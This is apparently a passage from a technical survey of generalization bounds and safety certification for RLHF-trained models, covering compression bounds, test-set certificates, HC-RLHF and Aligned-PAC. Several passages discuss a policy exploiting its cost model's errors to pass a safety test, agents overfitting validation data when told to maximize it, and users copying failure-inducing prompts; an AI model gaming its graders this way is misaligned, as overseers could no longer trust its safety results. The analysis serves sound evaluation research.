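In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the training labels of standard image classifiers with random ones, and the networks still reached a training error at or near zero.

Suppose a reward model is flexible enough to fit 33,000 comparisons perfectly even when their outcomes are coin flips. Its training error is then 0, but its true error is 50 per cent, because no model can predict a new coin flip. A bound on the gap between these two errors that depends only on the model class and the number of examples has to hold for every distribution of labels, including this one, so it must allow a gap of at least 50 percentage points. The same bound applies when the labels come from careful raters, so it can't guarantee that the model does better than chance, even if the model fits those labels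 perfectly and predicts new ones well.

Bounds of this kind rely on uniform convergence, meaning that training error is close to true error for every hypothesis in the class at once. The finite-class and VC bounds both work this way, as does a bound for reward models in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), whose proof bounds the largest gap between training loss and expected loss over all parameter settings. If some settings fit noise, the bound has to allow for them, even though training on real labels may never reach them.

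Nagarajan and Kolter argued in 2019 that uniform convergence bounds may be too loose even if they count only the networks that training on real data actually produces. As a toy example, suppose there are a billion equally likely inputs, each with a mirror image. A learning algorithm takes 50,000 examples and returns a rule that is right everywhere except on the mirror images of its training inputs. The rule's true error is 0.005 per cent. But the mirrored training set is exactly as likely a sample as the original, and the rule gets every example in it wrong. A uniform convergence bound has to cover the gap between the rule's error on that sample and its true error, so its margin must be almost 100 percentage points, even though the algorithm generalizes almost perfectly.

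The argument is about a method of proof and is not evidence that networks generalize badly. It also does not rule out bounds whose margin depends on which network the training returned.

### Paying for description length

PAC-Bayes bounds have such a margin. The finite-class derivation divides the permitted failure probability δ equally among the hypotheses, but the union bound works with any division. Before seeing the data, we choose a prior P that gives each hypothesis h a weight P(h), with the weights summing to at most 1. The share for h is then δ · P(h).

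By Hoeffding's inequality, the true error of one fixed hypothesis exceeds its training error by more than t with probability at most e^(−2mt²), where m is the number of examples. Setting this equal to δ · P(h) and solving for t gives a separate margin for each hypothesis. The failure probabilities add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ).

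The more probable a hypothesis is under the prior, the smaller its margin. The class can still include networks that fit noise without weakening the guarantee for the others.

A compression bound gets its prior from a code that represents each hypothesis as a string of bits. If the description of h takes C bits, then ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C, where the second term accounts for marking where the description ends. A margin of ten percentage points requires about 35 training examples per bit. A compression bound is useless in the mirror-image example too, because the rule's description has to identify its 50,000 training inputs, which takes about 790,000 bits and gives a margin of about 230 percentage points.

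The bound holds however the learner found the hypothesis, so gradient descent need not have reached the best fit. The description of the hypothesis needs no bits for anything fixed independently of the data, including the architecture, the random starting weights and, for fine-tuning, the pretrained model.

In its general form, a PAC-Bayes bound covers a learner that returns a probability distribution Q over hypotheses, and KL(Q ‖ P) replaces ln(1/P(h)). The bound can still be too loose to be useful for large networks. Tang and colleagues work out the penalty for a policy trained by stochastic gradient descent, treating the last phase of training as random motion around a stable optimum. Suppose Q and P are normal distributions over 4 billion independent weights, and Q's standard deviation is half of P's for each weight. The KL divergence is then at least 1.3 billion. With 31,000 prompts,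 the sampling margin is over 140, while rewards range only from 0 to 1. A useful bound requires a network that performs well and has a very short description.

### Bounds for language models

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, did this for next-word prediction. They trained versions of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, on a public collection of web pages. They counted each document as one example, because the tokens (words or parts of words) within it depend on one another. The loss was the average number of bits needed to encode each token with the model. This loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the actual next token a probability near zero. To cap it, they mixed a small share of random guessing into every prediction.

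SubLoRA shortens the model's description by restricting what training can change. It builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a large weight matrix as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices containing far fewer numbers. SubLoRA generates those thin matrices from a still shorter list of numbers by a fixed random projection. The experiments used lists of 5,000 to 200,000 numbers, which were rounded to a few levels and compressed.

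| Training method | Bound, bits per token | Held-out text, bits per token | Bound on next-token error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 | 96.4% |
| LoRA only | 13.09 | 11.21 | 100% |
| Random projection only | 14.59 | 13.85 | 96.5% |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 | 100% |
| Random guessing | 15.62 | – | 99.99% |

SubLoRA's bounds guarantee better performance than random guessing, so they aren't vacuous. But the bound is weakest for the ordinary model, which predicts held-out text far better than the others. The SubLoRA model writes mostly gibberish, such as "But girls 3 temperature she are It A Grove came". The theorem guarantees that this model has learned something general about English, but it gives no useful guarantee about the model people would want to use.

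The bounds depend on real structure in the text. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, the bounds got worse, and the bound on next-token error became vacuous. Larger models, with up to 849 million weights, had bounds about as good as the small model's, so the margin does not depend on the number of weights.

A smaller SubLoRA experiment comes closer to reward modeling, fine-tuning GPT-2 to give yes-or-no judgements about text. The error bound was 35 per cent for recognizing duplicate questions and 39 per cent for judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. When training started from random weights instead of the pretrained model, the bounds were 72 and 53 per cent. Pretraining evidently allows a useful classifier to be described in far fewer bits. The guarantees are still weak. About 70 per cent of the sentences in the grammar dataset are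 acceptable, so a program that always answered "acceptable" would err only about 30 per cent of the time.

The other way to reduce the margin is to count more examples. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) treats each token as an example. Tokens aren't independent, but the difference between the loss on each token and its expected value given all the preceding text has mean zero, whatever that text is. Azuma's inequality bounds the average of these differences much as Hoeffding's inequality does for independent draws.

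With 1.2 trillion training tokens, a bound can be informative even if the model takes many bits to describe. Lotfi and colleagues computed bounds for Meta's published LLaMA2 models with the weights rounded to two bits, without changing how the models were trained. These models write fluent text, unlike the SubLoRA models. The bound on next-token error is 47.5 per cent for the model with 7 billion weights and 58.3 per cent for the one with 70 billion. At exactly two bits per weight, the length of the description adds about 6 points to the training error for the smaller model and 20 for the larger, so the larger model has the worse bound even though it fits the text better.

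The theorem covers only new draws of the next token for contexts already in the data. If a web page contains half a sentence, the bound covers the ways that sentence might have continued, but it doesn't cover contexts that appear nowhere in the data, such as a user's new prompt. Lotfi and colleagues point out that many contexts have a wide range of plausible continuations, so a model can't do well just by memorizing the actual ones. They also estimated the quantity in the bound for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found a 97.9 per cent correlation with accuracy on other tasks. This is evidence that the quantity is informative, but it comes from a few models of the same family and isn't part of the guarantee.

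RLHF also has a different goal from predicting web text, so a bound on prediction loss can't establish whether a model gives good answers. The chat versions of LLaMA2 had worse bounds than the original models because training a model for dialogue makes it worse at predicting ordinary text.

### A bound for a model trained by reinforcement learning

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) bounds the accuracy of a model's answers instead. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer, for example by running unit tests on code, and the result replaces the reward model's score. The base model was Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights.

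A model's answer depends on which prompt arrives and which tokens the model happens to sample. The distribution of sampled tokens changes with the model, but the derivation requires the same random draws for all hypotheses. The proof handles this with the Gumbel-max trick. At each step, the sampler draws a random number for every possible token from a fixed distribution, adds it to the model's score for that token, and picks the token with the highest total. Each token has the same probability as in ordinary sampling, but the random numbers don't depend on the model, and together with the prompt they fully determine the model's answer.

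Suppose there are m prompts with n sampled answers each, and C is the number of bits that describe how the fine-tuned model differs from the base model. With probability at least 1 − δ, every fine-tuned model in the class satisfies

true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) · √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) ).

Sampling more answers per prompt reduces only the factor in front, which is already close to 1 for moderate n. The number of prompts and the length of the description determine the rest of the bound.

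The bound's complexity penalty depends only on the final model, so the training procedure can use a less restricted model as a teacher. First, the teacher learns from the checking program by reinforcement learning, using a LoRA adapter of ordinary size. Then a more restricted student learns to imitate the teacher. The student writes an answer, and the teacher's probabilities provide a training signal for every token in it. The student can adjust only 16 numbers at each of 249 places in the network, or 3,984 in all. Finally, the procedure rounds each number to one of five levels. When Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues trained equally restricted models directly by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, the bounds were 15 per cent lower on average.

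For mathematics, the finished description takes 7,726 bits, which is less than a kilobyte. This includes 80 bits to specify the five levels and 4 bits to specify the number of levels, chosen from ten options. Multiplying 7,726 by ln 2 gives 5,355, and the two smaller terms add 22, for a total of 5,377. Dividing this by twice the number of prompts (2 × 456,285) and taking the square root gives 0.077. With 64 answers per prompt, this is multiplied by 1.125, so the margin is 8.6 points.

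Running the model on every prompt would be expensive, so they measured its accuracy on 4,096 prompts chosen at random. This adds another 2.2 points at δ = 0.05. The same calculation for all four domains gives these margins:

| Domain | Prompts | Description, bits | Margin for description | Total margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 8.6 points | 10.9 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 6.1 points | 8.3 points |
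| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 5.5 points | 7.7 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 3.7 points | 6.0 points |

These totals agree with the reported gaps of 6 to 11 points between the students' measured accuracy and the bounds. The bounds are 9 to 51 points above the base model's accuracy, so they guarantee an improvement. The largest gain is on database queries, where the base model is right about 5 per cent of the time and the bound is about 56 per cent. Some of that gain may come from learning the required answer format, since the checker rejects correct queries in the wrong format.

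Without the extreme compression, the bound would be worthless. The teachers' adapters need close to 10^8 bits, on average 14,796 times as many as the students' adapters. At that size, the margin on the mathematics prompts is about 900 points. Even the smallest standard LoRA adapter produced vacuous bounds for this model.

The guarantee therefore covers only the student. The students keep 84 to 97 per cent of their teachers' accuracy, so a developer would have to choose between a more accurate model without a guarantee and a less accurate one with it. Compression may also remove some abilities sooner than others. In an experiment by Lotfi and colleagues, rounding the weights of GPT-2 models more coarsely reduced their recall of random number sequences much faster than their recall of patterned ones. A student could keep general problem-solving methods but lose isolated facts.

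The theorem also requires that the prior not depend on the training prompts. The base model adds no bits because it belongs to the prior, but many of the prompts come from public datasets, which could have been in Qwen3.5-4B's own training data. Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues don't discuss this possibility. If it happened, the proof would no longer apply, and the model's accuracy on those prompts could overstate its accuracy on new ones.

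The compression also looks unnecessary. Each training run used 64 prompts at each of 200 steps, or at most 12,800 different prompts. The final teacher and student for mathematics therefore saw less than 6 per cent of the available prompts between them, so the accuracy measured on a random sample was already mostly accuracy on prompts they had not trained on. Testing only on prompts that no run had used would make the description length irrelevant. Another theorem in the same paper confirms this for fresh data from any chosen distribution.

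The reward is the hardest part to transfer to human feedback. A unit test gives the same result on the same program every time, and the accuracy that the theorem bounds is defined as passing that test. In RLHF, the reward model's score could replace the test, and the proof would still work. But in the three-part decomposition by Tang and colleagues, the theorem would then bound only the sampling error and leave the reward-shift error unchanged.

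### Stability under a change of one example

Another family of bounds is based on how much the trained model depends on any single example, not on a count of hypotheses or bits. An algorithm is uniformly stable if replacing one training example never changes the trained model's performance on any input by more than a small amount. A training example and a new one from the same distribution are interchangeable before training, so if swapping them hardly changes the result, the model can't do much better on examples it has seen than on those it hasn't.

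Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, apply this idea to policy optimization with a KL penalty. They prove an upper bound on the shortfall in the penalized objective that falls roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts. The rate doesn't depend explicitly on the number of features. They also analyze policies that gradient ascent has only partly optimized, which is closer to practice than assuming an exact optimum.

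The theorem still requires far more steps than are used in practice. With T steps of full gradient ascent, the bound contains an extra term that falls as T^(−1/4), so matching the statistical error takes about n² steps. For the stochastic version, which uses one prompt at a time, the term falls as T^(−1/8), so it takes about n⁴ steps. For the 31,000 prompts that InstructGPT used at this stage, these are about 10^9 and 10^18 steps. The experiments on verifiable rewards trained their policies for 200 steps. Fewer steps than the theorem requires may be enough, but the theorem doesn't show this.

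The setting is also linear. The main assumption is that, for every prompt and response, the part of the features that the training prompts do not cover shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. The constant in the bound is larger when the features vary less in the least-varied covered direction, so it may depend heavily on the number of features even though the rate doesn't. The experiments are simulations with 24 and 32 features.

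Most importantly for learning from human feedback, Li and colleagues assume that the true rewards are available during training. They prove that optimization recovers the true reward weights exactly if the prompts are varied enough, which is possible only because the training signal, unlike human choices, contains no error. They conclude that RLHF can learn policies that generalize from limited feedback, but their theorems concern generalization from a limited number of prompts with perfect feedback on each. They also warn that applying the results where the linear model is wrong could lead people to underestimate alignment errors.

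### What a bound for a reward model would take

These results do not include a bound for a deep reward model trained on comparisons, but *VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) states one. Its reward model converts a prompt into random weights on objectives such as safety and helpfulness, converts each response into random features, and computes the reward from both. The bound adds a penalty of slightly more than √(D/(2N)) to the training error, where N is the number of comparisons. D is the KL divergence between the distributions of the weights and features and a fixed prior, summed over all N comparisons. Each additional comparison increases D as well as N, so the penalty need not shrink with more data.

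This bound can never fall below 50 per cent. If the variables followed the prior, the model would treat both responses alike and would be wrong at least half the time. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of k can change the probability of any event by at most √(k/2). The training error, averaged over the comparisons, must therefore be at least 1/2 − √(D/(2N)), and the penalty adds more than the √(D/(2N)) subtracted here. The theorem therefore can't establish, for any data, that the model predicts preferences better than a coin flip. The method may still work well in practice, and Biao Liu and colleagues report that it does better than existing methods on data that GPT-4 labelled.

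A compression bound has no such barrier. It is unclear whether anyone has computed one for a reward model trained on human comparisons, but the figures for verifiable rewards allow a rough estimate of what it would guarantee. Suppose a reward model consists of a frozen language model and an adapter of 3,426 bits, the shortest in those experiments, and predicts 73 per cent of its training comparisons correctly. With 33,000 independent comparisons, the margin is 19 points, so the guaranteed accuracy is 54 per cent, hardly better than chance. With 500,000 comparisons, the margin falls to 5 points and the guarantee rises to 68 per cent. Reducing the margin to 10 points with only 33,000 comparisons would require an adapter of about 930 bits.

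A developer with several hundred thousand comparisons could therefore obtain a meaningful bound, provided that such a small adapter can learn to predict human preferences. The experiments above suggest that a pretrained model can sometimes learn a task with very few bits, but no theorem guarantees that it can learn to predict preferences this way. The comparisons must also be independent of one another and of the language model's training data.

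Such a bound would cover only how often the reward model predicts choices correctly on pairs like those in the dataset, but the theorems about policies need a limit on the size of the reward error.

The results of Fluri and colleagues and the reward-shift bound of Tang and colleagues apply to deep networks unchanged because they hold for any reward model, but they take the model's average error as given. Theorems that derive this error from the number of comparisons apply only when their assumptions about the reward function hold, as they might when only a new last layer is trained on top of a frozen network. When all of the reward model's weights are trained, the theory can therefore describe how an error would affect the policy, but it doesn't give a useful bound on the error itself.

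## Certifying a trained model on fresh data

A developer can avoid relying on the weak bounds for deep networks by testing the finished model on prompts that were not used to train or select it. This test requires no theory of how training works.

### No failures in n tests

Suppose the model gives an unacceptable response to a random prompt with probability p. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). If p is above 3/n, the chance of passing all n tests is below e^(−3), or 5 per cent. So if the model passes them all, p is at most 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. After 300 tests without a failure the limit is 1 per cent, and after 3,000 it is 0.1 per cent. For confidence 1 − δ, the limit is ln(1/δ)/n.

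Statisticians call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, medical writers have discussed it since 1975, and regulators require it for estimating the risk of a side effect that no trial participant had. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact limit, 1 − δ^(1/n). For 30 tests the exact limit is 9.5 per cent, while the rule of three gives 10, and the two get closer as the sample grows.

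If the model fails some tests, the upper limit is the failure rate at which that many failures or fewer would occur with probability δ. For 10 failures in 1,000 tests, this limit is 1.7 per cent. Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser limit of 4.9 per cent because it allows for much more random variation than rare failures have. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, argues that researchers should routinely report results using this test-set bound.

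A model passes reliably only if its true failure rate is far below the limit. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least one of 300 tests.

The 95 per cent is also not the probability that a passing model is good. Suppose a company tests 1,000 models on 300 fresh prompts each. Ten of them never fail, and the other 990 have failure rates just above the 1 per cent limit. All ten good models pass, along with about 48 of the others, so more than four-fifths of the passing models exceed the limit.

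### Errors in grading

A person or another model has to decide whether each response is acceptable. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers of medical trials that found no adverse effects to ask how thorough the detection methods were. The same question applies to the grader. If a grader misses half of all failures at random, the recorded failure rate is p/2, and the limit rises from 3/n to 6/n. If the grader always overlooks one kind of failure, such as a plausible but false medical claim, the test gives no limit for failures of that kind.

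False alarms have the opposite effect. If a grader rejects 1 per cent of good responses, a perfect model has only a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300 tests. Developers can measure false alarms by asking experts to check the rejected responses. Misses are harder to measure when failures are rare, because a random sample of accepted responses then contains very few of them.

### Reusing the test set

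The rule of three no longer holds if a developer uses the test to choose a model. If 100 models each fail on 1 per cent of prompts, their failures are unrelated, and all are tested on the same 300 prompts, the chance that at least one model passes on every prompt is over 99 per cent. The union bound corrects for this by dividing δ by 100, which raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1 to 2.5 per cent.

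That correction is enough only if all 100 models existed before the first test. Later models often depend on earlier results, which can make test scores far more misleading even if the test questions remain secret. Suppose someone answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions at random, 1,000 times over, and learns the score of each attempt. They reverse all the answers in every attempt that scored below half, then answer each question by majority vote. The final answers score about 79 per cent on this test, but the same method would be right only half the time on new questions.

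*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies how large a test set must be to withstand such feedback. For k models chosen in advance, the required size grows as ln k. If each choice can depend on earlier scores, it grows as √k in the worst case. For 10,000 models, ignoring constants, the required size is proportional to 100 instead of about 9. With a single score, a leaderboard can keep the ln k growth by announcing only clear new records. But with several criteria, such as accuracy, safety and cost, many more models can be the best in some respect. Allouah and Duchi prove that a number of criteria proportional to ln k is enough to bring back the √k growth.

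Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks, using up to 32,768 submissions that each routed prompts at random between two existing models. In one version, the attacker saw task scores only for submissions that no earlier submission had beaten on every task. The final combination ranked first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 95 per cent of trials on average. This happened in 48 per cent of trials when the attacker saw only the overall score, and only when it set a new record. These attacks were deliberate, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has the same effect.

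Ordinary development seems to do much less harm. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes tuning a model and reporting its results on the same data as common. For example, the developers of the language model RoBERTa kept the version with the highest validation accuracy and reported results on that validation data. Yet studies that collected new test sets for old benchmarks have mostly found that improvements carry over to the new data.

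Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, propose an explanation related to compression bounds, namely that successful research strategies have short descriptions. They let AI agents search for good models on eight tasks, including reward modeling on HH-RLHF. A fresh agent that received only the training data and a 32-token summary of the winning strategy largely matched the original result. A summary that short can't carry many accidental features of the validation set. But when the agents could access the validation data and were told to maximize the validation result at all costs, the validation result was more than 10 per cent better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

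A developer can also limit what each test reveals. If the only result used in the search is whether a candidate beat the previous best, the union bound can cover all possible sequences of answers. For 50 candidates and 5,000 test examples, Bertran and colleagues calculate a margin of 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 points for the seventh improvement, which any of 14 million sequences could have produced.

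*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to systems that repeatedly modify themselves. Its method reveals only which candidate, if any, replaces the current system, and requires stronger evidence as the number of possible histories grows. In the experiment, a language model proposed changes to a classifier for 200 rounds, with 2,000 test examples. Under a rule that didn't correct for reuse of the test set, up to 20.7 per cent of the accepted changes brought no real improvement. The new method accepted no such changes, and its final accuracy gain of 7.02 points was almost the same as the best competitor's 7.04. Reuse had little effect on the overall result, however. Even without a correction, the test set overstated the final gain by less than half a point.

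### Making release depend on a test

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), make a safety test part of the learning algorithm. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a measure g of undesirable behavior, which is positive when the behavior is unacceptable, and a tolerated failure probability δ. The algorithm a, trained on random data D, must satisfy

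Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The algorithm splits the data in two. It uses the first part to find a candidate that performs well and looks likely to pass the test. It then uses the second part to calculate an upper confidence limit for g. If the limit is at most zero, it returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns "no solution found".

Thomas and colleagues tested this in a simulation of insulin treatment. In 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never returned a new treatment policy that made low blood sugar more common. An ordinary algorithm often did, although its objective penalized low blood sugar.

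The formula counts "no solution found" as safe. An algorithm that produces only unsafe candidates can therefore meet the condition at δ = 0.05 by releasing one in twenty of them, even though every model it releases is unsafe. Thomas and colleagues also exclude harms that the user didn't think to specify. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that the method certifies the solution it returns but can't regulate a model that someone else has already trained.

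### High-confidence RLHF

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* introduces HC-RLHF, which applies the Seldonian approach to language models. The method trains a reward model on comparisons of helpfulness and a cost model on separate comparisons of harmfulness. It then trains the policy to maximize reward while keeping its average cost, plus a deliberately large margin, below a threshold τ.

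Finally, the policy answers m prompts that the developers set aside, and the cost model scores the answers. HC-RLHF releases the policy only if

average cost + t · s/√m ≤ τ,

where s is the standard deviation of the costs and t comes from Student's t distribution. With the 4,000 prompts and δ = 0.1 used in the experiments, t is 1.28, so the margin is only 2 per cent of a standard deviation.

Under the theorem, the probability that HC-RLHF returns a policy whose true average cost exceeds τ is at most δ. This assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which holds only approximately, even for a large sample, so Thomas and colleagues' term for such an algorithm is "quasi-Seldonian". A version based on Hoeffding's inequality avoids this assumption but requires a known range of possible costs, and its margin is 1.7 per cent of that range. Both versions assume that the prompts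 the policy receives in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

Sampling error is thus a minor concern with 4,000 prompts, and the choice of what to measure matters more. An average can hide serious failures. If 90 per cent of responses have a cost of −4 and the rest have a cost of +10, the average is −2.6, and the policy easily passes at τ = 0.

As with rewards, comparisons don't determine where zero lies on the cost scale, but the test result depends on it. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, adds terms to the training loss that push the costs of harmful responses up and those of harmless responses down. HC-RLHF leaves these terms out, so a negative average cost doesn't by itself show that the responses are mostly harmless.

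The most serious problem is that training and testing use the same cost model. A policy that has learned to exploit the cost model's errors can therefore pass the test even on fresh prompts. Detecting this would require human graders, or at least an independently trained model.

The experiments used three models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights. To check the guarantee, the researchers ran HC-RLHF 30 times on the smallest, with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. Every candidate passed the safety test, and the cost model rated every one as safe on a large held-out dataset. By the exact zero-failure formula, 30 successes put the failure rate below 9.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, just under the permitted 10. The evidence is weaker than this bound implies, because the runs used resampled versions of the same data. Because no candidate failed, the experiment also doesn't show whether the test would reject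 an unsafe one.

HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF were compared at five thresholds, with one run for each. Both methods met the three loosest, but only HC-RLHF met the two strictest. In a separate comparison on 100 prompts, GPT-4o-mini judged HC-RLHF's answer less harmful 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times, with 25 ties. This second comparison has the advantage of a grader that the policy wasn't trained against, but a difference of this size could still be due to chance.

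### Testing against a population of requirements

The methods above test one measure of behavior on one distribution of prompts. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, extend PAC learning to many requirements at once and call the result Aligned-PAC. Each requirement is a triple (ℓ, D, τ) of a loss function, a distribution of examples and a threshold. A model h meets the requirement if its average loss on D is at most τ.

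For a self-driving car, one requirement might limit how far the car departs from human driving in normal traffic, and another might limit the probability of a collision in hazardous situations. Because the requirements are separate, very accurate imitation of routine driving can't compensate for collisions. The hazardous situations also have their own distribution, so they can count heavily in the test even if they are rare on the road.

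The requirements come from a distribution T, and the goal is a model with the lowest possible probability of violating a random requirement from T. Ordinary PAC learning is the special case with a single requirement, where the goal is to minimize the loss itself. Aligned-PAC treats alignment as a question of generalization, namely whether a model that meets the requirements used in training also meets others from T.

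To measure this, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua take the amount by which the model's average loss exceeds each threshold, square it, and average over requirements. They call this average R(h; T) for the whole population and R(h; T_tr) for the training requirements. The mis-alignment gap is

G(h) = R(h; T) − R(h; T_tr).

A large positive gap means that the model meets its requirements much less well in general than in training. A small gap is reassuring only if the model also meets its requirements in training, since a model can do equally badly in both settings.

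### How many tests the gap requires

The simplest way to estimate the gap is to draw N requirements from each of the two groups, test the model on k examples per requirement, and subtract one group's average from the other's. If all losses and thresholds are between 0 and 1, N = 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² and k = 1/ε are enough to put the estimate within ε of the true gap with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this means about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million examples. An error of 0.01 isn't especially small here, because a model that exceeds every threshold by 0.1 has an average squared violation of 0.01.

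The total number of examples grows as 1/ε³ because testing more requirements doesn't remove the error from testing each one on only a few examples. Suppose the loss on every example is a coin flip between 0 and 1 and the threshold is 1/2. The model's expected loss is exactly 1/2, so it meets the requirement. But its average loss on k examples is above 1/2 about half the time, so the measured squared violation averages 1/(8k) instead of zero.

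A second estimator reduces the growth to 1/ε². It first scores many requirements using one example each, then estimates how much the average score would change as the number of examples per requirement doubles to 2, 4, 8 and so on. For each correction, it splits a requirement's examples into two halves and compares the score of the whole with the average score of the halves, which cancels most of the random error. The bound on the correction's variance falls by a factor of four with each doubling, so the corrections that use many examples need few repetitions.

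Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no estimator can improve on the 1/ε² rate, either in examples or in fresh requirements. Their result doesn't determine how many tests are needed. With the constants from the proof and δ = 0.05, the second estimator uses about 440 million examples at ε = 0.01, six times as many as the simple one. It needs fewer than the simple one only when ε is below about 0.0015, and at that crossover both need about 20 billion. The proven minimum at ε = 0.01 is only 156 fresh requirements.

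### The pass-all certificate

A developer who only wants to show that violations are rare can use far fewer tests. To certify the model, the developer draws n requirements from T, tests the model on k fresh examples of each, and accepts it only if its measured loss is within the threshold for every requirement.

Suppose the model's true loss exceeds a requirement's threshold by more than a margin γ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the model passes that requirement's test with probability at most e^(−2kγ²), which is one half when k = ln 2/(2γ²). If the model violates more than a fraction ε of all requirements by this margin, it fails the test for a randomly drawn requirement with probability at least ε/2. It then passes all n tests with probability at most e^(−nε/2), which is at most δ when n = 2 ln(1/δ)/ε.

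For ε = 0.01, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formulas give 600 requirements with 35 examples each, or 21,000 examples in total. The number of requirements matches the rule of three for a grader that misses half of all failures, which gives a bound of 6/600, or 1 per cent. If requirements are hard to write but examples are easy to get, a developer can use more examples per requirement to catch more of the violations. With 150 examples each, only 316 requirements are needed.

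The margin is a weakness for safety requirements because their thresholds are usually low. If a requirement allows collisions in 1 per cent of hazardous situations, a car that collides in 10 per cent exceeds the threshold by only 0.09, which doesn't count as a violation under the certificate. Reducing the margin to 0.01 requires 3,466 examples per requirement, or about 2.1 million in all.

Good models can also fail. Suppose the threshold for every requirement is a 10 per cent error rate, and the model errs 2 per cent of the time on each. With 35 examples per requirement, four errors on any one requirement are enough to fail, and the model passes all 600 tests only about 5 per cent of the time. At a 1 per cent error rate, it passes 78 per cent of the time. If a developer responds to a failure by changing the model and repeating the same tests, the guarantee no longer holds. A new certificate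 requires fresh requirements or a correction for reuse.

### Meeting the training requirements

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also prove a theorem about training. Their algorithm repeatedly trains a model on a weighted mixture of the requirements, then increases the weights of those the model violates most. The final system picks one of the resulting models at random each time someone uses it. This system meets all the training requirements if a single model exists that meets almost all of them by a margin, and if training always finds a nearly optimal model for the current weights.

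The second assumption is strong, since nobody can verify it for a neural network. The theorem also requires a very large number of rounds, each of which trains a model. For 600 requirements, ρ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it requires about 30,000 rounds, where ρ is the room to spare minus the training procedure's error. The guarantee holds only on average over the random choice of model, so individual models in the collection may still violate requirements.

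### What Aligned-PAC leaves open

The training theorem doesn't cover new requirements, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's main open question is how many training requirements a learner needs in order to meet unseen ones. The union bound gives a simple answer for a finite class when the learner knows its exact loss on each training requirement. For 2^100 hypotheses, about 365,000 requirements are enough to bring the violation rates in training and in the population within one percentage point of each other. For deep networks, this count has the same problem as ordinary bounds based on the size of the class. A developer can still certify a finished model without knowing how many training requirements are needed, but can't tell in advance whether training on a thousand of them will produce a model that passes.

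All the guarantees also depend on who writes the distribution T and how. At ε = 0.01, a model can violate every requirement about, say, privacy and still qualify for the certificate if those requirements make up less than 1 per cent of T. Adding near-duplicates of one requirement increases its weight without covering anything new. A checklist of 600 requirements that experts considered important is not a random sample from a population, so passing it supports no statistical conclusion about requirements that aren't on the list.

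Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could generate requirements from a description of the intended behavior. If the generator stays fixed, its random outputs define a distribution, and the theorems apply. A generator that analyzes a model's failures to look for missing requirements might find more problems, but its output would depend on the model, which the theorems don't allow. A developer could use an adaptive generator to improve the model and a fixed one to certify it.

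The generator and the learner may also have the same blind spots, especially if both are language models trained on similar text. If neither recognizes a certain kind of manipulation as harmful, the generator won't write a requirement against it and the learner won't avoid it. Drawing more tests from the same generator wouldn't reveal the problem.

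## What happens in deployment: changed inputs and rare harms

The bounds and certificates described so far limit an average over a fixed distribution. Once a model is in use, its inputs may come from a different distribution. Even if they don't, a low average doesn't rule out harms that are too rare to show up in tests but still occur when people use the model billions of times.

### How the inputs change

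Suppose a model fails on one test prompt in 100,000. Some users look for prompts that make it fail, and once one of them finds such a prompt, others can copy it. If copies make up 1 per cent of traffic, the failure rate is a thousand times the rate in the test.

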